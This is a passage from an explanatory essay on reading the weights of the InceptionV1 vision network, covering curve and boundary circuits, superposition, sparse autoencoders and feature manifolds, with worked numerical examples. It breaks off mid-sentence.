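### Jumping over the bottleneck

In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, the bottleneck reduces 256 channels to 32. So much information has to pass through these 32 channels that they often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name. This is another reason to read the expanded weights instead. If $B_{ki}$ is the weight from input channel $i$ to bottleneck channel $k$, and $V_{jk}(u,v)$ is the weight from there to neuron $j$, the expanded weight is

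$$E_{ji}(u,v) = \sum_k V_{jk}(u,v)\, B_{ki}$$

For example, suppose a curve channel and a fur channel feed two bottleneck channels, and a neuron takes input from both of these at one position:

| | Weight from curve channel | Weight from fur channel | Weight to the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck channel 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Bottleneck channel 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The expanded weight is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 from the curve channel and 2 × (−0.5) − 1 × 1 = −2 from the fur channel. So curves excite the neuron and fur inhibits it, which isn't obvious from either set of weights alone.

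The expanded weight ignores the ReLU on the bottleneck channels, so its predictions can be inaccurate. If the curve channel has an activation of 1 and the fur channel 0, both bottleneck channels are positive, and the neuron receives 1.5, as predicted. If the fur channel has an activation of 1 and the curve channel 0, the first bottleneck channel gets −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. The neuron then receives −1, while the expanded weight predicts −2, which has the right sign but is twice as large.

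The bottleneck also makes the expanded weights less independent than they look. All 96 neurons in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b share the same 32 bottleneck channels, so some of the similarity between their expanded weights comes from the architecture.

### From edges to curves

The path to the curve detectors starts in conv2d0 with Gabor filters. The weights of these neurons form a few light and dark stripes that fade towards the border of the window, so each neuron responds to edges at one orientation. Each neuron's response also depends on which side of the edge is lighter, but the filters usually come in pairs with opposite weights.

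The next layer, conv2d1, contains complex Gabors, which detect edges but mostly ignore which side is lighter. This layer uses a 1×1 window, so each connection is a single number. A complex Gabor has positive weights from several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including the opposite member of each pair. If one filter's weighted sum is $s$, its opposite has the sum $-s$. Leaving biases aside, adding the two activations gives

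$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s) = |s|$$

which is large for an edge regardless of which side is lighter. Complex Gabors also tolerate small shifts in the edge's position, much like the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in cats.

In conv2d2, which has a 3×3 window, neurons start to combine edges from different positions. About a quarter of this layer's neurons detect lines. Others detect tiny curves, using weights that combine short edge segments with gradually changing orientations. The early curve detectors in mixed3a combine these shapes over a larger area, and the ten curve detectors in mixed3b rely mainly on the early curves and lines in mixed3a.

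Olah and colleagues describe this last step in the most detail. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation form a 5×5 grid in which the strong positive weights trace a curve and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. Short curves of the right orientation therefore excite the later neuron when they lie along the path of a longer curve. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. If an early detector is turned slightly relative to the later one, its positive weights are often stronger on the side where the two line up better.

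A simplified example shows how this produces graded responses. Suppose the path covers five positions, and the early detector of the same orientation has a weight of 0.5 at each. A complete curve that produces an activation of 1 at each position adds 2.5 to the sum, and one interrupted at two positions adds 1.5. This would explain why imperfect curves activate 3b:379 weakly, and why it makes sense to count these responses as part of curve detection rather than a second function.

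The curve detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, and the group calls these responses echoes. The negative weights may explain why the detectors in mixed3b don't have them. If an early detector has an activation of 1 for its own orientation and 0.3 for the opposite one, a later neuron can add its activation and subtract that of the detector for the opposite orientation. The later neuron then gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 from the right curve and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 from the opposite curve. The ReLU turns the negative value into zero, which removes the echo.

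In the tests on photographs described earlier, curves at the wrong orientation gave 3b:379 strongly negative pre-activations. This fits the reading that early curve detectors with opposing orientations inhibit the neuron, and it could have been predicted from the weights alone.

The weights also help explain the comb-like lines that appear along the curves in feature visualizations. Some neurons in conv2d2 detect a line with smaller lines sticking out at right angles, and the later curve detectors use these neurons. The detectors' preference for combs therefore probably comes from earlier layers, though this doesn't show whether the combs are useful or only a side effect.

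### The same weights at different angles

Reading the weights of each curve detector separately would take a long time. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that much of the work repeats itself, because many neurons detect the same feature at different orientations, sizes or colours. They call this equivariance. In mathematics, a function $f$ is equivariant to a transformation $g$ if

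$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

For the curve detectors, $x$ is a patch of an image and $f(x)$ is the list of ten activations. On the left side of the equation, $g$ rotates the patch by a tenth of a full turn, and on the right side it moves every activation along by one place. Rotating the image therefore has the same effect as renumbering the neurons. The equation holds only approximately, because the ten neurons don't cover all orientations evenly. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later searched the same network for features in combinations of neurons.

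The weights have the same symmetry. If an early curve detector excites a later one along an arc, turning both detectors by 90 degrees gives another pair whose weights form the same arc, also turned by 90 degrees. Ten early detectors and ten later ones would have 100 grids of weights between them. If the symmetry were exact, these would be rotated copies of just ten grids, one for each angle between the two detectors.

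Neurons that respond differently at different orientations can also combine into ones that don't depend on orientation. Curve detectors arranged to bend around a centre make a circle detector. If they face away from the centre, they make a detector for what the group calls an evolute. The two detectors have similar inputs, so distinguishing them requires the positions of the weights, not just a list of the strongest inputs.

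Olah and colleagues also used equivariance to make a prediction. They trained a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1, with half of its neurons forced to come in 16 rotated copies. If their reading of InceptionV1 was right, this network should learn similar families of features. They found versions of InceptionV1's curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parting fur. This is some evidence for their reading, because nobody had told the network which features to rotate. But the researchers built in the rotated copies and matched the features by eye, and the network classified images very badly. The result supports the idea that these families are natural for a vision network more than it supports the idea that anyone has read InceptionV1's weights correctly.

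The symmetry in InceptionV1 is approximate, because one neuron in a family may have slightly different connections or respond to an extra pattern. Someone who studies one neuron and assumes that the others are copies could miss these differences.

### Fine texture next to smooth texture

Most people would expect a vision network to detect curves, so it is fairly easy to guess how its weights might do it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examines a family of neurons that the group hadn't expected. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond to fine, rapidly changing detail (high frequency) on one side and smooth, slowly changing patterns (low frequency) on the other.

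The photographs that activate these neurons most strongly often show a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the neurons also respond to brushed metal next to a shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark, so they don't simply detect the boundaries of objects. When researchers rotated artificial patterns with a different frequency on each side, each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

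A network could build such a neuron in at least two ways. The earlier neurons might detect small changes in frequency at a particular orientation, and the later neuron would add these up along a line. Or the earlier neurons might detect high or low frequencies regardless of orientation, and the later neuron would get its orientation by weighting them differently at different positions. Both would produce the same feature visualizations but different weights.

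The weights support the second design. For 3a:110, most of the strong inputs from conv2d2 come from two groups of neurons. One group appears to respond to fine textures and the other to smooth ones. One excites 3a:110 on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The same two groups supply all the high-low frequency detectors, in different spatial arrangements.

To check that these groups were more than an impression, the researchers factorized the weights. They approximated the weight from each earlier neuron $i$ to each detector $j$ as a sum of two parts:

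$$w_{ji}(u,v) \approx \sum_{f=1}^{2} S_{jf}(u,v)\, C_{fi}, \qquad C_{fi} \ge 0$$

$C_{fi}$ is how much neuron $i$ belongs to group $f$, and it is the same for every detector. The grid $S_{jf}$ contains detector $j$'s weight on that group at each position, with positive values for excitation and negative ones for inhibition. This is a one-sided non-negative matrix factorization, since only $C$ has to be non-negative.

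The five largest values of $C$ range from 0.93 to 0.55 in the high-frequency group and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the low-frequency group, so neither group depends on a single neuron. The inputs that matter here are directions in conv2d2. This fits *Zoom In* somewhat better than it fits the front page's claim about each neuron, although many neurons in each group also seem to have a describable texture of their own.

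A factorization into two parts always produces two parts, whatever the weights are, so the result alone wouldn't prove much. The researchers also tested how the two directions responded to artificial patterns of a single frequency. One responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of orientation. This is independent evidence because it comes from responses to images, not from the weights that defined the groups.

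The match isn't perfect. The high-frequency group also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may be why these colours appear in the feature visualizations. Also, conv2d2 contains a neuron, number 181, that detects a contrast between textures. If 3a:70 used that contrast directly, its weights from neuron 181 should form a positive stripe down the middle, but they follow the pattern of the high-frequency group instead. The researchers suggest that neuron 181 may respond more strongly to high frequencies. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the expected pattern failed to appear.

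The bottleneck could also make the two groups look cleaner than they are, because it already forces the weights through a small number of channels. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges this but reports that similar groups appear in networks without such a bottleneck.

### How boundary detectors use them

In mixed3b, the high-low frequency detectors mainly help detect boundaries between objects. The researchers ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the norm of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors, and eight of the top 20 took part in boundary detection. Boundary detectors are only one of many families in a layer of 480 neurons, so 40% is probably well above chance. The remaining twelve include detectors for other shapes and textures.

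For example, 3b:345 detects vertical boundaries. It has positive weights from high-low frequency detectors for vertical transitions, whether the fine texture is on the left or the right. It also receives input from detectors for edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. None of these cues alone reliably indicates an object's boundary, since shadows also produce edges and watermarks also produce changes in frequency. By adding up several kinds of evidence, the neuron can respond to boundaries in general. It is one of the clearest cases in early vision of a more abstract feature built from simpler ones.

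Negative weights also help build features. High-low frequency detectors inhibit neuron 3b:314, which detects a double boundary, where a change in texture would break up a region that should be continuous.

Boundary detectors also show how badly expanded weights can mislead over more than one layer. Let $L$ and $R$ be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right of a possible boundary. In simplified form, one high-low frequency detector computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(L-R)$ and its mirror image computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(R-L)$. A boundary detector that adds the two gets

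$$\mathrm{ReLU}(L-R) + \mathrm{ReLU}(R-L) = |L-R|$$

so it responds when the two sides differ. Without the ReLUs, the sum would be $(L-R)+(R-L)=0$. The expanded weights would suggest that fine texture has no effect on the boundary detector, although the detector depends on it. Voss and colleagues report this kind of cancellation between neuron 89 of conv2d2, which responds to texture, and 3b:345.

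The same arithmetic makes a complex Gabor respond equally whichever side of an edge is lighter. Both results depend on the ReLU, so anyone reading the weights has to know which ReLUs they can safely ignore. Voss and colleagues suggest looking at an earlier neuron's effect for particular images, or at the largest effect it could have for any image.

### A detector made mostly of negative weights

The black-and-white detector in mixed3a is a simpler case, and its weights amount to a short piece of logic. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from neurons that detect colours. The group reads the circuit as

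$$\text{NOT}(\text{colour}_1 \text{ OR } \text{colour}_2 \text{ OR} \ldots)$$

Because activations are never negative, negative weights can only lower the neuron's sum, and something else must raise it above zero. A positive bias would be enough. Suppose the bias is 1 and each colour detector has a weight of −2. On a grey patch no colour detector is active, so the neuron's activation is 1. If any colour detector reaches 0.5, the neuron's activation falls to zero. Between those two points it declines gradually, so the formula is an idealisation.

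Looking only at excitation would reveal almost no inputs that explain this neuron. Another neuron, 3b:208 in mixed3b, responds to black and white at the centre of its window. Its strongest inputs are neurons in mixed3a that compare black and white with colour. Expanding the weights back to conv2d2 shows more clearly that the overall effect is for colour detectors to inhibit the neuron at the centre. This simplification is correct, unlike the one for the boundary detectors.

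### Writing the weights by hand

In the examples so far, the group explained the weights after seeing them. A harder test is whether the explanation is complete enough to build something that works. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes an artificial neural network that the group constructed, without training, to reproduce the curve detectors of mixed3b.

According to Olah, the group reimplemented hundreds of neurons across five layers with a small Python program that filled in the weights. He calls this a clean-room reimplementation, a software term for rebuilding a program from a description of how it works without copying the code. Here the description was the group's theory of the curve circuit, in which Gabor filters feed line detectors, which lead to early curves and then to full curve detectors, with excitation along the curve and inhibition from the opposite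 orientation. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, too many to guess suitable values one by one. The symmetries probably made the program much shorter, since a single template can supply the weights for every orientation.

The group then tested both networks on drawn curves of different radii and orientations and compared the curve neurons' responses. Cammarata and colleagues report that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones", and *Zoom In* describes them as significantly mimicking the originals. Both judgements are qualitative, with no stated threshold for how large a difference would have counted as a failure.

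The hand-written network's success is still impressive, because mistakes in the early layers would have carried over into the later ones, with no training to correct them. If the theory had left out the inhibition from opposed curves, for instance, the artificial detectors might well have had echoes that the originals lack. The experiment shows that the algorithm the group described is enough to detect curves roughly as these neurons do.

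The hand-written network doesn't show that InceptionV1 uses only this algorithm, because different programs can produce the same output. For example, a program that fitted arcs directly to the edges in a drawing could also respond to the right radii and orientations. This objection would be much stronger if the group had studied only InceptionV1's responses. But the group took the main idea from InceptionV1's weights, and the hand-written network then showed that the idea works.

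A more serious limitation is that the artificial detectors, unlike the originals, aren't robust to changes in colour and texture. Drawn curves with a controlled radius and orientation test the part of the behaviour that the theory covers best, but photographs also contain fur, shadows and low contrast. The hand-written network therefore captures the geometry of curve detection but not everything that makes 3b:379 useful on real images. Cammarata's studies of how shape neurons gradually incorporate information from texture neurons may explain some of the difference.

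### Could someone find a story in any weights?

Someone explaining a curve detector can choose among 256 inputs and interpret either sign of a weight as support for the explanation. They could say that a positive weight from a perpendicular line provides useful contrast, or that a negative one stops the neuron from responding to corners. If either sign would count as support, the weight's sign is not evidence for the explanation.

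The neurons' names aren't fully independent of the weights either. The group sorted the neurons of early vision into families based partly on what they responded to and partly on how the network built them from earlier neurons and used them later, and it spent only a few minutes on some of them. If someone names a neuron "line detector" partly because it has strong weights from edge detectors, those weights can't then confirm that the network builds lines out of edges. This is less of a problem for the curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, because the group tested their responses separately with artificial images.

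Another worry is that the examples were selected. To illustrate the connection between early and later curves, Olah and colleagues showed four detectors at right angles to each other, chosen because their weights were especially clean. They also chose their colour example for its simple circuit. Suppose the weights were random, so that each of ten curve detectors had a 50% chance of being excited by the same orientation and, independently, a 50% chance of being inhibited by the opposite one. Each detector would then have a 25% chance of getting both signs right, and the chance that at least four of the ten did so would be about 22%, so four selected examples would be weak evidence on their signs alone.

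The evidence is much stronger if the pattern holds for the whole family. If the signs were random, the chance that all ten detectors would have both signs right would be $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million. Olah and colleagues say that every pair of early and later curve detectors with similar orientations has the excitatory pattern, and that opposite orientations inhibit in the same way. The positive weights also have to lie along a curve that turns with the detector, which random weights would almost never do.

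So chance can't explain the curve circuit, but something other than the proposed feature might still produce orderly weights. For example, Voss and colleagues found that the weights in the last layers of InceptionV1 form horizontal bands. They found the same bands in other networks that end by averaging each channel over the whole image, which suggests that the architecture contributes to them. Smooth or symmetrical weights therefore suggest that the network has learned something, but they don't confirm any particular account of what it has learned.

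A blind test would help. Researchers could take a traced circuit, randomly swap the names of the earlier neurons, and ask people who haven't seen the circuit to explain both versions. If people found the false version just as convincing, the explanations would be worth little. Researchers could also ask people to predict the sign and position of weights they haven't seen. The Circuits articles don't seem to include a test like this.

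Some of the group's findings are more convincing than a list of plausible inputs, because the weights could easily have turned out differently. The high-low frequency detectors could have got their orientation in two ways, and the weights showed which one the network uses. The circle and evolute detectors use similar inputs in different arrangements, and swapping the arrangements would contradict the detectors' names.

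### What the small weights might do

The explanation of the curve circuit still covers only the large weights. Olah and colleagues report finding no sign of a second cause of activation in the curve detectors' weights, but they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. Voss and colleagues ask how much of the explanation lies in weights like these, and answer, "We don't know".

How much the small weights matter depends on the images. A neuron might have 6,400 weights, of which 100 equal 1 and the rest are 0.05 or −0.05 at random. If every input has an activation of 1, the large weights add 100 to the sum, while the small ones mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 4. In that case, someone who explained only the large weights would predict the neuron very well. But an image that activated only the inputs with small positive weights could add around 150 to the sum.

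The share of the weights that such an explanation covers also depends on the measure. The 100 large weights make up 86% of the total if each weight is squared, as in the L2 norm, but only 24% if absolute values are used. Ranking by L2 norm therefore tends to make the unexplained part look small.

Real activations vary far more than this, and InceptionV1's small weights are unlikely to be random. Some probably help the curve detectors work across different colours and textures, which would explain part of what the hand-written network lacks. Others may carry a weak second function, or traces of features that the network spreads over many neurons. The small weights could also contribute to the fragility of the curve detectors. Each possibility would require a different addition to the group's account, and we can't tell from the pattern of large weights which additions are needed.

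One way to find out is to remove small weights and see what remains. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) searches for a sparse set of connections that keeps a single feature nearly unchanged. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that in AlexNet, the circuit for a typical category needs only 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score on the paper's measure. These results suggest that most connections contribute little to any one output, but the missing 15% of the score could still reflect much of what makes a neuron hard to describe.

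Voss and colleagues also hoped that networks with few nonzero weights would be easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* later described language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. This removes the long tail of small weights from newly trained networks, but not from InceptionV1.

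## Does the building continue in higher layers, where neurons mix several features?

InceptionV1 has seven more modules above mixed3b, where the curve and boundary circuits end. If the composition hypothesis holds there too, these modules should combine shapes and boundaries into animals and vehicles, through weights that people can still read. Olah and colleagues offer two examples. Their dog-head circuit is the best evidence for composition above early vision. Their car circuit is just as clear at first, but one layer later no single neuron represents cars.

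### Dog heads facing left and right

About a hundred of ImageNet's labels are kinds of dog, so it isn't surprising that many neurons in InceptionV1 respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues traced one group of these neurons across four layers. Some respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right, and the network keeps the two pathways separate for three layers. At each step, each pathway inhibits the other through negative weights. Neurons in the last of the four layers have positive weights from both pathways, so they respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this step "unioning over cases".

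The two pathways inhibit each other. Let $L$ and $R$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. If each pathway subtracted the other's evidence in full, the last neuron would compute $P = |L - R|$, just as the simplified boundary detector did with texture. A clear left-facing head might give $L = 1$ and $R = 0.2$, so $P$ would be 0.8. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts might be equally good evidence for both directions, so that $L = R = 1$ and $P$ would be zero. Olah and colleagues say only that the circuit has some properties of a logical "exclusive or", so a real jumble would probably weaken the response without removing it.

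They therefore count the circuit as evidence that the network doesn't just detect a collection of textures. They were somewhat surprised that training had produced such an elaborate solution when a simpler one was available.

The positions of the weights support the Circuits thread's interpretation that the network builds complex features from simpler ones. Neurons that respond to a head with a neck have positive weights from head detectors only on the side where the head belongs. In the union step, the positive weights from left-facing and right-facing head detectors extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts of both can meet at the same point. A network that only counted dog parts would not need these arrangements.

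However, according to a footnote in the essay, parts of heads also influence the later detectors directly, without passing through the left and right pathways. Suppose these direct connections add $(L + R)/2$ to the last neuron's sum. The clear head now gets 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and the jumble gets 0 + 1 = 1. The two pathways would still exist as described, but a jumble of parts would produce over 70% of the response to a real head. Olah and colleagues don't report how strong the direct connections are.

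There is also less evidence for the neurons' names than for those of the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues point out that someone could render a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles, which would serve the same purpose as the drawn curves did for 3b:379. An even simpler check would be to flip photographs horizontally and see whether the two pathways swap responses. Olah and colleagues planned an article to test their theory by editing the circuit's weights, but none of the nine articles on the thread's front page is about dog heads. The circuit makes it likely that composition continues beyond early vision, but it doesn't show how much of the network's dog recognition depends on it.

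### Where the car neuron goes

The car detector in mixed4c, which looks for windows above and wheels below, would be an ideal input for a still more abstract vehicle neuron. Olah and colleagues expected to find something like a purer car detector in the next layer. Instead, the car neuron's weights spread the feature over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The thread's standard example is 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its feature visualizations show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as distinct objects. Olah and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the neuron responds to a subtle property they share, such as a shiny pair of round things.

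The pose-invariant dog neuron also responds to more than one kind of image, but people recognise left-facing and right-facing dog heads as one category. The distinction between an invariant neuron and one that mixes features therefore depends partly on human categories. Later weights could help us distinguish the two. If every later neuron used the cat and car responses of 4e:55 for the same purpose, we'd have some reason to look for a category we had missed. If later neurons separated the responses again, 4e:55 would seem to store two unrelated features.

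Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for interpreting weights. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 5 × 5 = 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can consider separately. Suppose 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, has a weight of 0.3 to a later neuron that responds to dogs and buses. The weight might exist because car fronts are evidence for buses, or because cat legs resemble dog legs. The weight also makes cat faces count as evidence for buses, and other weights may have to cancel that effect.

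In the car circuit, mixed4c already has a neuron for cars before later neurons mix cars with dogs, so the mixing doesn't come from a failure to tell the two apart. Olah and colleagues use the term superposition for this spreading of a feature over shared neurons, which presumably lets the network represent more features than it has neurons. They argue that a later layer can still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The essay doesn't trace the weights that would do this, so it doesn't show that the recovery happens.

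### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows how recovery could work. Suppose neuron A responds to poodles and neuron B to huskies, and the network also has to represent cars. It can let a car activate both neurons. The next layer then reads out the three features with ordinary weights, a bias and a ReLU:

| In the patch | A | B | Poodle: ReLU(A − B) | Husky: ReLU(B − A) | Car: ReLU(A + B − 1) |
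|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Husky | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Poodle and husky | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Poodle and car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Two neurons can represent three features if only one is present at a time. When a poodle and a husky appear together, the next layer detects a car and no dogs. A weak signal can also be missed, because a car at half strength gives A = B = 0.5, which leaves the car readout at zero.

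Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. If poodles and huskies occurred independently, each in half of all patches, the error would affect a quarter of patches. If each occurred in 1%, it would affect one patch in 10,000. Features can also overlap much less in a large layer. Two random directions in the 832-neuron layer mixed4e typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in magnitude, compared with 0.71 between the car and either dog in the example. Olah and colleagues refer to the same geometric fact, that a space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

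Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. One of their small networks receives five features as a list of numbers $x$, squeezes them into two dimensions, and tries to reproduce the original list:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The matrix $W$ compresses the five numbers into two, and its transpose expands them back to five. Errors on some features count more in the loss than errors on others. When all the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were usually zero, it stored additional ones in overlapping directions, which caused some interference. The ReLU makes this possible by removing small negative errors.

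The toy model is the main theoretical support for superposition, and it explains why one network could contain both clean neurons and mixed ones. But the researchers chose the toy model's features and so knew how many there were, while nobody has a list of the features in InceptionV1. The toy model makes superposition a plausible cause of the mixing in 4e:55, but doesn't show that it is the actual cause.

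Superposition would also mean that the weights are easier to interpret than they seem. Suppose a later neuron has a weight of 1 from A, which responds to poodles and cars, and −1 from B, which responds to huskies and cars. These weights are confusing if we read them one neuron at a time, because cars seem to both excite and inhibit the later neuron. They make sense if we treat each feature as a direction, with $(1, 0)$ for poodles, $(0, 1)$ for huskies and $(1, 1)$ for cars. If $w$ is the list of weights and $d$ is a feature's direction, the feature's effect on the later neuron is $w \cdot d$, which is 1 for poodles, −1 for huskies and 1 − 1 = 0 for cars. The later neuron therefore distinguishes the two breeds and ignores cars. Someone who knows the directions can read the circuit, but they first have to find the directions without being told what the features are.

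### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curves

Olah and colleagues hoped in 2020 that researchers might "unfold" a network so that each polysemantic neuron became several pure features. The tool that researchers later used most for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton applied it to the five layers of early vision. It approximates the activations $x$ at one position as

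$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total activity of the features. The penalty is meant to push the autoencoder towards explaining each activation with a few features, as superposition assumes the network does.

Gorton sampled ten positions from each training image, favouring those with large activations so that less of the computation went to backgrounds. Each autoencoder trained on 5 billion activations and had two to eight times as many features as there were neurons. In mixed3b, Gorton used only the 5×5 branch, whose 96 neurons yielded 768 features. Gorton also compared a commonly used copy of InceptionV1 with the original and found small differences in one type of layer that significantly changed the copy's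 behaviour. Correcting these let Gorton study the same network as the Circuits thread.

Gorton tested the features with drawn curves, as the Circuits group had done, and some responded at orientations that the group's ten curve neurons don't cover. The layer already contained information about these orientations, but in combinations of neurons.

Other features separated the different things that mixed neurons respond to. The autoencoder split neuron 44 of conv2d1, which the Circuits group couldn't categorise, into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edges. It also split 3b:376, which detects boundaries but prefers fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

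The autoencoder split 3b:359 less cleanly. This neuron responds to curves at two very different orientations, and the autoencoder found a feature for each, plus a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty increased, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger. This fits the idea that the network has two separate curve features, but it also shows that the result depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

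Gorton looked at images from ten levels of each feature's activation, not just the strongest, which avoids one of the problems with quick labels. Still, Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and presents examples without trying to show systematically that they are typical. The paper also doesn't report how well InceptionV1 classifies images when the autoencoder's approximation replaces the real activations, which matters because a dictionary could contain many clear features and still leave out details the network needs.

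Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, split polysemantic neurons by their inputs instead. For each image, they identified which earlier neurons in a ResNet caused a neuron's response, then grouped the images by those inputs. Each group became a "virtual neuron" with its own circuit. For a neuron like 4e:55, this might separate responses driven by whiskers from those driven by headlights. The method relies directly on composition, since it only works if different meanings arrive through different inputs. But it divides one neuron at a time, so it doesn't combine the parts of a feature spread over many neurons.

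### Branches that specialise

Gorton's choice to study a single branch of mixed3b relied on an earlier finding that related features cluster in the same branch of an Inception module. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021), one of the thread's articles, reports this finding. The four branches of a module can't exchange information until the module joins their outputs. All 30 curve-related neurons of mixed3b are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the probability of this would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. In mixed3a, all nine detectors that compare black and white with colour are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of 256 neurons.

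A need for a larger window to detect curves does not seem enough to explain the specialisation. The 5×5 branches of mixed3a and mixed3b specialise differently, although the two layers contain fairly similar features: the first has no curve detectors and the second has no colour detectors. The article proposes a feedback loop during training: the first half of a branch learns parts that the second half can use, and the second half learns features that can use those parts. This fits the bottleneck, since 96 neurons sharing 32 intermediate channels will do better if they need similar inputs. If this explanation is right, specialisation is a sign of composition, because it arises from what the later features need from the earlier ones.

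Features in superposition can spread across several branches of a layer. After the original publication, Gorton trained an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together. Curve features were still among the most concentrated, with up to about 80% of their positive weight in the 5×5 branch. But no feature was entirely in that branch, and many were spread across several. In mixed5b, near the end of the network, a preliminary experiment found only a small fraction of features concentrated there. An autoencoder trained on one branch will therefore miss features that cross into others.

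*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the search to mixed4a through mixed4e, the layers with the dog and car circuits. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often end up with many dead features, which never activate. A k-sparse autoencoder has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the $k$ most active features at each position, here 32, and sets the rest to zero. Bozoukov trained one on each whole layer, with 16 times as many features as neurons and about a billion activations per autoencoder.

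In mixed4b, features in the 5×5 branch responded to animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left or right. The same branch in mixed4c had a mixture of pose features and more general animal features, and in mixed4d and mixed4e its features were often specific to one kind of animal. Bozoukov also traced a path from features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b to one animal feature in mixed4c, and from there to features for fluffy white dogs and dog legs in mixed4d.

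This looks a lot like the dog-head circuit, with a union over two directions followed by more specific features. It would be valuable independent support, but the method leaves room for doubt. To find what a feature led to, Bozoukov removed the activations at a position where it was active and looked for the largest change in the next layer. This removes every feature at that position, up to 32 of them, so a different feature may have caused the change. The paper also describes the mixed4c feature in two different ways, as detecting animal faces and as detecting animals near the bottom of the image.

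The evidence for specialisation has a similar weakness. Bozoukov counts the mixed4c feature as specialised because about 40% of its norm comes from the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons, or 12.5%. A random direction would have about 12.5% of its squared norm in that branch, so the norm of that part would be about 35% of the total ($\sqrt{0.125} \approx 0.35$). If the 40% refers to the norm rather than its square, it is barely above chance. The same calculation gives about 45% for mixed3b, so Gorton's 80% for the most concentrated features is still well above chance.

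### One curve or many curve detectors?

Sparse autoencoders assume that each feature is a single direction. Curve detectors are a good case for questioning this assumption because orientation is continuous. As a curve rotates through a full turn, the activations of mixed3b should change gradually and return to where they started, tracing a closed loop. A continuous shape like this in activation space is called a manifold.

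A dictionary of single directions can only approximate a loop piece by piece. Suppose the loop is a perfect circle in two dimensions and the autoencoder can use only one feature at a time. With 10 evenly spaced features, the worst-placed curve is 18 degrees from the nearest feature, and the approximation loses 9.5% of the squared length. The worst loss is 2.4% with 20 features and 0.6% with 40. A larger dictionary could therefore keep adding curve detectors without any change in the network. Gorton's new detectors show that the layer carries information about the missing orientations, but how many there are may depend more on the autoencoder than on InceptionV1.

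Splitting a manifold into many features can also crowd out other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found in a toy model that autoencoders can slightly lower their training loss by covering a circle with more and more features, possibly at the expense of rarer ones. This is a realistic concern with 768 features in a branch full of curves. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, saw the same fragmentation for days of the week and calendar years, and concluded that people should interpret groups of features together. The interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic, noting that a group of features can still reveal the manifold's shape, although no single feature can.

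*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to InceptionV1. Nick Cammarata, who had labelled curves by hand for the original study, was a co-author. The method replaces single directions with blocks of directions and keeps only the few most active blocks. The size of a block's activation shows whether a concept is present, and the position within the block shows which version of it. One 16-dimensional block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. The method found one curve feature with orientation as an internal coordinate, in place of ten neurons or an even larger number of autoencoder features.

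They then broke down the block's output $m(\theta)$ for a curve at angle $\theta$ into waves:

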